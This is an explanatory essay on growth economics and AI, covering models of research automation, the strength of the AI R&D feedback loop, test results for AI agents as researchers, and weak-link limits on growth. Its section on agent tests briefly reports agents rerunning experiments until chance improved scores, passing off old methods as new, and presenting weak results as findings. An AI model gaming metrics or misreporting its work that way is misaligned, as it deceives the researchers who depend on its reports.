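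This is why the new loop needs a contribution from software, chips or production. If AI did all general research and 10% of chip research, the total would be 1.04, which is just enough. AI could also do 46% of production work, which would lower human labour's share of income from 0.6 to about 0.32. The loop would then be about as strong as the population loop with a land share of 1/3.

Trammell and Korinek note that Kremer's model is mathematically the same as a model of full automation, with people in place of capital. If machines did all the work, only natural resources would stay fixed. These earn less than 5% of income today, so the feedback loop between ideas and growth would be far above the threshold. The strength of the feedback loop before the demographic transition is less certain. Using the English estimate of land's share of income, it was hardly stronger than the loop that automated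 general research would create.

Trammell and Korinek put the strength of automated general research at about 1/3 rather than 0.54. In their version, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1% in total, including the effect of the extra capital that results. The right figure depends on which kind of improvement the 3.1 measures, but both 1/3 and 0.54 are well below 1.

### Automating production, research or both

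Davidson and colleagues' formula applies to one family of models. Trammell and Korinek compare a wider range, and the table summarises their results for long-run growth. "Accelerating" here means the growth rate keeps rising but output is finite at every date.

| What AI automates | Condition | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| Production | natural resources do not limit output | accelerating |
| Production | natural resources keep a fixed share of income | faster, but constant |
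| Research | λ below β | faster, but dependent on population growth |
| Research | λ equal to β | accelerating |
| Research | λ above β | explosive |
| Research | extra researchers cannot push growth past a ceiling | faster, up to the ceiling |
| Research | new inventions quickly destroy the profits of old ones | faster or slower |
| Both | most cases | explosive |

Automating production is a more dependable route to fast growth than automating research. If 5% of income goes to natural resources, 1% annual growth in technology would produce 20% annual growth in output, compared with about 1.5% when human labour limits production. Automating research alone could have almost no lasting effect on growth, or it could have a more extreme effect than automating production alone.

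With λ/β at about 1/3, automating research alone would leave long-run growth dependent on population growth. If the population grew by 1% a year, automating research would raise long-run growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. If the population were constant, growth would still fade, but more slowly than without automation.

Growth could still be very fast before it fades. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the human brain in ability and efficiency, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. The stock of chips has doubled roughly every ten months for six years, and spending on information-processing equipment is still below 2% of US output. Research effort could therefore rise a long way before a shortage of people to build chips held it back.

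Suppose technology is growing by 1% a year, β is 3.1, and research effort rises tenfold and stays there. Growth jumps to 10% a year but falls back to about 1.4% after twenty years. By then technology has risen by 89%, compared with 17% if effort had not changed. Technology eventually becomes about twice as advanced as it would otherwise have been, a level effect. Trammell and Korinek add that such a burst could hasten the arrival of machines that also do production work, and the acceleration might then become permanent.

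### How uncertain the β values are

The β of 3.1 for general research may not apply to machines, because it describes a growing population of human researchers. As the share of people in research rose, their average ability probably fell. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ekerdt and Wu that λ/β would be about 3/5 without this decline, which corresponds to a β of about 1.7. A laboratory that runs many copies of its best AI researcher avoids the decline. Automated general research would then contribute about 1 instead of 0.54 to the explosion condition, which is about enough to reach the threshold without any contribution from other sectors.

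AI could also change λ. Doubling the size of a computer system may add more to research output than doubling the number of people, because people communicate slowly while a larger system can work as one unit. Nobody has measured this for AI doing general research.

AI could also lower β if ideas are hard to find partly because no person can learn everything relevant to a problem. An AI that could hold far more knowledge would be less limited by this. But if useful ideas are running out, a better researcher would not help much. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing, and say AI may solve a problem with the fishermen but would not change "what is in the pond".

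*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, 2024) discusses work by Klüppel and Knott, who found instead that past ideas make new ones slightly easier to find, with a β between about −0.02 and −0.24. Taken alone, this would make growth accelerate even without AI. But they also estimated λ at about −0.1, which means that adding researchers slightly reduces the flow of ideas. If that were true of machines, automating research would do no good. A negative λ more plausibly reflects badly organised research than a law of discovery, and Klüppel and Knott suggest that companies have become worse at managing research.

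A deeper problem is that we can estimate only the ratio λ/β from the usual data. If growth stays steady while the number of researchers keeps rising, β may be high, or extra researchers may add almost nothing because experiments must be done in sequence. In the second case, λ and β would both be near zero, and millions of virtual researchers would also add very little, even though λ/β is the same. Trammell and Korinek think AI might raise the limit on useful parallel work, but they can only speculate about how far.

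The estimate for software matters most for the six-year simulation, and it is very uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026) estimates that AI labour per chip doubles 1.07 times when cumulative research effort doubles, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. This number corresponds to 1/βS in the explosion condition, so the interval implies a βS between about 0.4 and 2.2. At the low end of Tadepalli's interval, software would contribute only 0.45, and adding 5% automation everywhere else would bring the total to about 0.78, too low for growth to explode. At the high end, AI would need to do only 40% of software research to reach the threshold.

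### When machines cannot replace people smoothly

The explosion condition also assumes that AI can replace people smoothly. If AI does 20% of research tasks, a thousandfold increase in AI labour raises total research effort fourfold, and a millionfold increase raises it about 16-fold. Research effort can keep growing without limit, even though people still do the other 80% of the tasks. This is hard to believe if a project needs every one of its tasks, because the tasks people do would then limit the whole project.

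Tadepalli dropped the assumption, objecting that it implies enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In his model, AI and people do different tasks that research needs in combination, so the tasks only people can do cap total research, however many machines there are. Given his estimate of how poorly one task substitutes for another, the cap is only about 1.8 times the human level when AI can do 20% of the tasks. Each time the share of human-only tasks halves, the cap rises almost sixfold.

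The outcome in this model therefore depends on how fast the human share of the work shrinks. For acceleration to sustain itself, AI must become both more efficient, so that the same chips do more research, and more capable, so that it can do more of the tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks still left to humans limit the pace of research. Capability gains alone would spread a fixed stock of chips thinly over more and more tasks.

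The return to each kind of progress must be above 1 for the loop to accelerate. Tadepalli estimated a return of 1.07 for efficiency, just above the threshold. For capability he estimated 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, using the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. When he drew values at random from the range of uncertainty, AI progress became self-sustaining in 49% of the simulations. The share was 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

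These results support part of the argument made by Davidson and colleagues, who also found that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. But 49% is far from a confident prediction, and Tadepalli's simulations cover AI progress, not growth in the whole economy. His model also assumes that each advance in AI automates the same proportion of the remaining human tasks. If the last tasks are unusually hard, for example because they require judging which questions are worth asking, the capability return would fall.

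He also counts only the chips that run the automated researchers, not the ones that AI companies need for training and experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) lists both experiments and training data as possible limits on software progress. An economy with a vast number of virtual researchers could still make slow progress if it had few chips for testing their ideas. Trammell and Korinek raise the related concern that research may need information that only real economic activity produces, such as what people learn on the job. If so, the speed of research would depend on how fast the whole economy grows, not on how many machines do research.

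### Simulations in which AI alone is not enough

Almeida and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion. They modelled two kinds of knowledge, general technology and AI, each of which makes researchers in the other field more productive. In their main scenario, the parameter for how quickly ideas get harder to find is the familiar 3.1 for general technology and 0.4 for AI, a figure from the semiconductor industry, and λ is 0.8 in both fields. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, growth settles at 1.6% a year in general technology and 5.2% in AI, without accelerating.

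They also ran the model with projections of US population growth falling from about 0.5% to −1% a year by the end of the century. AI at first grew much faster than its long-run rate, but slowed after about ten years. Long-run growth in both fields then declined along with the population. They concluded that AI alone may not be enough to keep ideas accelerating, and that an explosion would require unlikely parameter values.

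In this model, feedback between the two fields outweighs diminishing returns if the product of their λ values is larger than the product of their β values. In the main scenario these products are 0.64 and 1.24, so diminishing returns outweigh the feedback. But if β for AI, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, were 0.2, the value that the explosion condition uses for chips, the β product would be 0.62, just below 0.64, and growth would accelerate. With a β of 1, as for software, growth would be far from accelerating. The outcome therefore depends on whether AI is more like chips or software, which the model doesn't determine.

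In Almeida and colleagues' model, people still do the research. AI makes them more productive, but higher output does not pay for additional AI researchers. The model leaves out the link that is supposed to replace population growth, so population unsurprisingly still determines long-run growth. The result is good evidence that better tools for human researchers would not restore the feedback between ideas and growth, but much weaker evidence about machines that replace those researchers. AI still has a large effect in the main scenario, where 1% growth in researchers produces 1.6% growth in general technology, compared with about 0.26% without AI.

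The negative growth rates they report for a shrinking population also cannot be literally correct. Their equations only add ideas, so growth would approach zero and technology would level off, as in Jones's Empty Planet.

*Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?*, an article on the OECD's AI website, draws on this work and adds that AI could make research less efficient by increasing routine work and the number of results that nobody can reproduce. In one study that Almeida and colleagues cite, AI gave bioscience researchers more data to check and standardise and more laboratory robots to supervise, and took up more of their time. These problems would reduce the gain from using AI in research, though machines may later take over some of the checking.

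### Where the comparison with population fails

A new researcher in the population loop took about twenty years to grow up, whereas a laboratory can copy a trained AI system as soon as it has the chips to run it. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations for the time a feedback loop takes to complete one cycle. A shorter generation time makes any feedback act faster. The generation time also determines whether growth can, even in theory, reach infinity at a finite date.

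Most growth models treat the feedback as continuous, but an AI company has to design and train one system before that system can help build the next. If each round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of rounds fit into any period, so output stays finite however large the gain from each round. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI does the work behind Moore's law, and growth reaches infinity only because each doubling of chip speed also halves the time until the next one. Factories need time to make new chips and laboratories need time to train models, so the time between generations will probably stop shrinking.

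Growth could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity. This weakens the literal prediction of a singularity in six years, but not the claim that growth could accelerate enormously. Ord also notes that such models usually measure how much AI labour a given amount of computing can supply and leave out gains in intelligence. Actual progress could therefore be faster than they predict.

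AI can be copied quickly only while chips are available. A farming family could raise more children on its own land, but AI needs chip factories and power stations that other people have to build. Neither chip production nor electricity generation seems likely to reach a physical limit soon. Trammell and Korinek report that the world uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it. But factories and power stations take years to build, so construction speed could limit the feedback loop long before physical resources do.

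Investment in machines also depends on expected profit, whereas people in the farming era had children regardless of whether inventions would be profitable. An invention earns money only until a better one replaces it, so if AI kept speeding up invention, each one would earn money for a shorter time and firms might stop paying for research. In one of Aghion and colleagues' models, where machines do the first stage of each invention and people must finish it, this effect can slow or even end growth. Governments could fund some of the research instead, as they already do for much basic science.

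Unlike the extra people in the population loop, who ate the extra food, machines do not buy the goods they make. Almeida and colleagues cite work by Gries and Naudé in which automation raises inequality, too few people can afford the additional goods, and growth stalls. This is a risk for firms that sell to households, but less of a problem for the loop itself, because firms can also buy chips and power stations to make more of both. Trammell and Korinek show that machines that can build more machines could support rapid growth even if reliance on human workers still limited the production of consumer goods. The loop would then depend on owners continuing to invest most of the income from the machines, and most people might see little of the gain.

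## How strong the feedback is in AI research today

If research done by machines can speed up further research, the effect should appear first inside AI companies. Their research is digital work with many clear measures of success. A company can also use a better model on its next project immediately, whereas a better chip must first be manufactured. The leading companies already do this. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

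Such figures show that AI does much of the work, but not whether each improvement speeds up the next one enough to keep the process going. The best available estimate is that the feedback is a little over half as strong as it would need to be, though this could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

### One turn of the loop

Cunningham and colleagues apply the ideas production function to algorithms, the methods for training and running AI, with A standing for algorithmic efficiency. A doubles when a new method can train a model to the same ability with half the compute (computing power). Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700.

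Better algorithms affect later research in two ways. They change how hard the next improvement is to find, which β measures. They also make AI models more capable, and more capable models do more of the research. Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms raises capability by c%, and a 1% rise in capability raises the flow of new algorithms by r%. Economists call such numbers elasticities. With human labour and compute fixed, progress accelerates if

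(1 − β) + c · r > 1

The two steps through capability happen in sequence, so their elasticities multiply. That product adds to the elasticity of the direct effect, which operates in parallel.

With invented values of β = 0.6, c = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and each doubling of algorithmic efficiency lowers its growth rate by about 13%. If models then become more useful to researchers and r rises to 1.6, the sum is 1.2, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%. Ideas still get harder to find at the same rate, but the models' greater usefulness more than offsets this. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because it needs no growth in human labour or compute.

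### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Nobody can observe r directly, so Cunningham and colleagues worked out how large it would have to be. They started with the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve when research effort (people, AI labour and compute for experiments) rises. Algorithmic efficiency, staff and chips have each roughly tripled every year, so 1% more effort eventually produces about 1% better algorithms.

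They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. Across models, doubling training compute is associated with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. Gaining one point therefore requires algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, which takes about 15% more research effort. If each one-point gain makes research at least 15% more productive, it provides enough extra research effort to achieve the next. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching models had raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

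The 9% comes from a longer comparison, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic released 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, and one found that it slowed them down. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its engineers reported being about four times as productive with Claude. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% a point.

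Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. A survey of technical workers by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% a point. Research also speeds up less than engineering does, because it needs other things too.

But the 9% is an average over a period in which models became much more useful. If productivity had doubled over the last four points alone, the recent figure would be 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon.

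The paper also allows a second, lower estimate. If a company spends its research budget sensibly, a 1% increase in an input raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of the budget. Estimates from 2023 imply that one index point is worth about as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of the same model. If AI labour takes 10% of the research budget, one point would then raise research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. For one point to raise it by 15%, AI labour would have to take between half and all of the budget. The 2023 estimates are out of date, and no laboratory has published AI labour's share of its research budget. That share is probably still small but growing quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

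The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9%, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' formula to these rates, still assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Productivity gain needed per index point |
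|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | small training runs | over 40% |
| 2.5-fold | the largest training runs | 18% |
| 3-fold | initial training of language models | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | all stages of development | 13% |
| 10-fold | all stages, newer estimate | 7% |

In the last row the threshold is below 9%, so the loop would already sustain itself. But if the surge in AI labour means research effort is now growing fivefold a year, the 15% becomes about 23%. Tadepalli reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which better knowledge of how fast efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress sustains itself. He also compares published estimates of the returns to software research, where 1 is the break-even point. They range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

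### Tests of AI agents as researchers

Other evidence comes from giving AI agents a research problem and judging the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU (AI chip) time and asked them to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The yardstick was a method recently published by people, which neither model had seen, in which an AI learns from its own earlier mistakes.

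Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% once the testers allowed for that. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and they presented old or useless methods as new in their write-ups. People would therefore have to check everything the agents reported, which would use up some of the time saved.

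The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human paper during training. Astra did best by partly rebuilding the published method, but neither model fully matched it. So the agents had trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. This is a single task, though, and Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested less well-defined work. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished conference papers, with six days, $3,000 of model use and additional chip time. The agent did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agent's papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

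The agent's first ideas were close to those of the human authors. It then tested them on small or artificial datasets, dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours, and presented weak negative results as findings. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, and the agent responded by adding caveats. It left more than half of its model budget unspent. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways.

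Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but the scores were low enough that bias is unlikely to explain them.

Agents do much better when a computer can score each attempt. Kirgis and colleagues list several such tasks on which agents have beaten human experts. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had agents compete to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, without internet access. Fable 5 and Opus 5 were far ahead of the other models, but no agent found a fundamentally new method.

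METR (2026) compared what agents and people achieve for the same money on a similar task. Human work cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in training speed. The agent's first gains were cheaper, but it made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that using more AI labour currently adds little to research once the easy improvements are gone. The agent's results come from a single run, so the exact point at which its progress levelled off means little.

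Results from November 2026 are mixed. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reports that five models fell short of the target on a set of 25 machine-learning research problems, which gave agents 12 hours and required them to design their own experiments. But METR's latest tests show fast gains in the skills that AI research needs (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). These skills are also getting harder to measure, so the tests could soon become less informative as their results start to matter more.

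An agent that fails to produce a good paper alone can still make people faster, so these tests don't contradict reports of higher productivity. The tests suggest that the work still left to people is mainly choosing good questions and recognising when an approach has failed. Anthropic reports that the share of its research work that AI completes with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If people still had to do the other 74% at their old speed, output would rise by about 35%, far less than fourfold. AI also helps with that work, so the gain is probably larger.

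Some company figures are even weaker evidence of the pace of research. The Decoder reports that, by OpenAI's count, token output per researcher more than doubled with GPT-5.6. That figure reflects how much text the models produced, but it doesn't measure research progress. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI judged that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

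### Do experiments limit research?

AI systems that do research also need chips to test their ideas. By one estimate, about 90% of the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training of its products. Running more of these systems would not by itself give a company more chips for experiments.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. The table shows what happens if the number of researchers rises a thousandfold, compute for experiments stays fixed, and the two inputs start out equally important.

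| Elasticity of substitution | Relationship between researchers and experiments | Research effort multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | useful only in fixed proportions | 1 |
| 0.5 | poor substitutes | 2 |
| 1 | moderate substitutes | 32 |
| 2 | good substitutes | 266 |

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this number from AI companies' data in 2025. Their results range from fixed proportions to good substitutes, which covers almost the whole table. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains that the disagreement is mainly about whether useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone cannot cause an explosion. If small experiments are enough, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute.

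The case for a tight limit is that many improvements only show their value at large scale. Algorithms have recently improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and compute. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising quality further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company has more compute.

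The counterargument is that researchers can already predict a good deal about large models from small ones, and machine researchers might improve those predictions. Companies have also had little reason to look for algorithms that suit small training runs, because their compute was growing so fast. If compute stopped growing, they would probably look harder. We can't tell from the historical data how well that would work, because compute grew throughout that period.

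Leaving out experiments also makes the feedback look stronger. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 for the return to efficiency, for example, measures research effort only by growth in staff. If research effort tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume when they include experiments, the same calculation would give 0.84, below break-even.

Compute may not be the only limit. A large training run can take three months or more, and extra researchers can't easily shorten it, though a company can keep improving a finished model in the meantime. Some bottlenecks may also be hidden for now because others limit progress first, according to a post on the website AI as Normal Technology by the team behind the two-paper test.

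Ho and Whitfill argue that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise and that experiments would help most. A laboratory could randomly vary how much labour and compute its teams get and see which made more difference. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask a laboratory's managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The compute needed for AI experiments is the main limit if doubling the researchers alone would help very little, but not if it would help nearly as much as doubling both.

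Spending records would also help, because as AI labour gets cheaper, its share of the research budget should rise if it can replace experiments and fall if it can't. OpenAI's 100-fold increase is consistent with replacement, but it would probably have happened either way because coding agents had only just become useful. It would also help if laboratories published the training compute of recent models, since estimates since 2024 are poor and the 15% threshold depends on them.

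Outsiders can only partly fill these gaps. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but has published only the totals. Epoch AI made a public list of more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5, mostly from published research and its own judgment.

### Narrow and broad capability

The discussion so far has treated capability as a single number, but the tests suggest that AI may improve much faster at some kinds of work than others. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful across the economy. Only narrow capability appears in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms, so AI could keep getting better at improving AI while helping hospitals, farms and builders only modestly.

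Broad capability accelerates only if better algorithms keep adding to it. Suppose the loop in algorithms has a strength of 1.2, as in the earlier example, but each 1% improvement in algorithms lowers their effect on broad capability by 0.3%. The total for broad capability is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, so it grows ever more slowly while algorithms accelerate. This could happen if AI gets good at coding from practice it can check automatically, while progress elsewhere needs data that are slow or expensive to collect.

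A narrow acceleration may also end early. If half the cost of training a model comes from a step that AI cannot improve, even eliminating the rest of the cost only doubles efficiency. A program that already uses a chip at 50% of its potential can also improve only twofold. Cunningham and colleagues call such temporary bursts "growth spurts".

In the population loop, the extra people improved ships, mills and medicine as well as farming. To replace that loop, AI would have to raise output across the economy, not only improve itself. If AI speeds up only AI research, the result is better algorithms for existing chips. That supplies the software part of the condition for an economy-wide explosion, but not the parts for production and general research.

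Narrow progress may still spread. An AI that only tries to score well on research benchmarks could discover how to learn a new job from a few examples, which would be useful almost everywhere. But there is little sign of broad gains in company results so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

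A smaller version of the economic loop already runs inside AI companies. Better models bring in more revenue, which buys more chips and data for the next models. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but investors still fund most of their spending, betting on future revenue. The loop can therefore continue for a while before AI is broadly useful, but only as long as investors expect AI to become so.

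## Why faster research may not bring faster economic growth

If AI made research on algorithms ten times faster, the economy would not grow ten times faster. Building houses, nursing patients and repairing pipes would take as long as before, until machines could do that work too. Economists use the term "weak link" for an essential task that is hard to improve. Because of weak links, some economists expect an explosion in AI capabilities but not in economic growth.

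Others reply that weak links stop mattering if machines take them over quickly enough. The models on both sides share most of their logic, but their forecasts differ widely because they assume different speeds of automation. So far, AI has reached the faster speeds only in work done on a computer.

### What unlimited software would be worth

Jones's 2026 essay *AI and Our Economic Future* uses computers as an example. People today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Although a computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

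Economists describe such an economy with this formula:

output = (w₁ · T₁^((σ−1)/σ) + w₂ · T₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

Each T is the quantity of one task compared with today, and each w is that task's share of total spending today. The exponents depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If σ is 1 or more, an unlimited supply of one task makes output unlimited. If σ is below 1, the scarce tasks limit output. At σ = 0.5 the formula for two tasks becomes simple:

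output = 1 / (w₁/T₁ + w₂/T₂)

Software accounts for about 2% of US output and everything else for 98%. Doubling the supply of software multiplies output by 1 / (0.98 + 0.01), a gain of about 1%. Ten times as much software raises output by 1.8%, and an unlimited supply multiplies it by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. Each gain is a one-time increase in the level of output.

In general, making a set of tasks unlimited multiplies output by (1/(1−w))^(σ/(1−σ)). The table applies this formula to software and to all cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, assume that cognitive work earns a third of national income.

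| Elasticity σ | Gain from unlimited software | Gain from unlimited cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5% | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 238% |

The gains in the last column are too low as a forecast, because the calculation keeps the quantity of every other task fixed. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who do it now could move to the remaining human tasks. If they are half the workforce and all of them move, the labour available for those tasks would double, and with σ = 0.3 the gain would be about 48% instead of 19%. The software figure also counts only the work that software does today. If programs took over other tasks, such as keeping a firm's accounts or designing its products, more than 2% of the economy would improve.

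Jones and Tonetti give two reasons to think σ is low. First, most studies of how easily machines replace workers find an elasticity below 1, and the average in one survey of them is 0.3. These estimates include the effect of firms automating more tasks, so σ itself should be lower still. Second, computers' share of income in US business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even though the amount of computing kept multiplying. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

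This shows that computers were poor substitutes for the rest of the economy over those decades. It is weaker evidence about AI, because a machine that can learn most jobs is a different kind of input from a faster chip.

### Automation since 1950

The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti also used weak links to explain past growth. In their account, a firm switches a task from people to machines when the machines become slightly cheaper, so the switch itself adds almost nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machines keep improving, while people barely improve.

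They estimate that in US business since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. At that rate, a machine that matches a worker today would be twice as productive as the worker in twenty years. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry they studied and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

Productivity in US business, after allowing for growth in labour and capital, rose by 1.2% a year. Machines earned about 35% of income, so a gap of 3.6 points contributed about 1.3 points. Everything else, including improvement in people's own performance, contributed about −0.1. Jones and Tonetti calculated that at least 87% of productivity growth would have disappeared if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, even with existing machines improving as they did. The unautomated tasks would have held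 everything else back.

This accounting needs a measure of how many tasks machines do, and none existed. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and to judge how far each was automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in US business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, taking over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti call the measurement "heroic", and the result depends heavily on it. If the true rate of automation was half their estimate, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

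The estimate also depends on which tasks firms automate next. Jones and Tonetti assume that these tasks will, on average, have above-average labour costs. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, and vice versa. Humans evolved over millions of years to walk and see, but not to play chess, so machines have the largest advantage in tasks that take people a long time. Large language models seem to fit the pattern, since programming is expensive labour and was among the first jobs they learned. But the assumption is untested, and without it the 3.6 would no longer be a minimum.

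### Simulated growth to 2040 and beyond

Jones and Tonetti look ahead with a model that adds weak links to a research-automation loop. Output funds research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in production and research. They use a β of 3 and a λ of 1, close to the values in earlier models, and run the loop at two speeds.

In the slower version, machines keep their historical advantage of 3.6 points a year. In the March 2026 version of the paper, growth in income per person rises from 2% to only about 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant 2% growth. The figures in Jones's slides for a talk in May are slightly higher, with a gain of 15%, while the gain in a January draft was 19%. The exact numbers therefore deserve little weight, but all three versions show a slow acceleration.

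In the faster version, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", all machines improve at the pace of the computer industry. In the latest figures, growth starts at 4.7% a year, and Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post on the newest version of the paper, reports that it reaches 13% by 2040. Growth is this fast even though the newest version also uses a σ of 0.2, which makes the weak links stronger. In the March version, income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 if machines can eventually do every task.

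Long-run growth depends on whether some tasks always need a person. If 3% of tasks do, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. Workers then earn nearly all income, because machine work has become almost free. If no task is permanently human, the feedback between ideas and growth is restored. But at the slower speed, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look the same for the next 75 years, so we cannot tell from recent growth figures which path the economy is on.

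The strength of the loop, where 1 is again the threshold for acceleration without outside help, is 0.95 in the slower version and 2.06 in the faster one. Below the threshold, long-run growth still depends on population:

long-run growth = strength × population growth / (1 − strength)

With population growing by 1% a year, a strength of 0.95 gives long-run growth of 19% a year, though the economy takes a very long time to get near it. With a constant population, it gives zero. Jones and Tonetti assume 1% population growth forever, but the world's population is projected to peak this century. So if automation continues only at its historical pace, it very nearly replaces population growth as a source of ideas. At the pace of the computer industry, it does so completely.

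### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Many people who work on AI predict economic growth above 10% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas do not dispute these people's forecasts for the technology, and write that an explosion in capabilities is already happening and will continue. But they think growth above 10% a year is "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years, and call 4–5% a more reasonable baseline.

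They suggest thinking first about how much richer people will be. Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, more than twice the usual American rate. At 10% a year, income would be 4.2 times today's after 15 years. At 16.6%, it would be ten times today's after 15 years and a hundred times after 30.

Moll and Imas accept that standard theory allows such growth. An undergraduate growth model produces it once machines replace labour, since a shortage of workers then no longer reduces the value of extra machines. But they argue that five assumptions must all hold:

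1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology grows explosively as a result.

The second assumption applies the weak-link argument to consumer demand. An industry adds to GDP growth in proportion to its share of spending. If automated industries account for 30% of spending and grow by 30% a year, they add nine percentage points to growth. If their prices then fall so far that they account for only 10% of spending, the same growth rate adds three points. Most spending would go to things that still need people or scarce materials, and output of those grows slowly.

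Jones warns in his essay that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the harms sooner. Many tasks must improve before output rises much, whereas an attack on one essential system, such as the banks, can do great damage.

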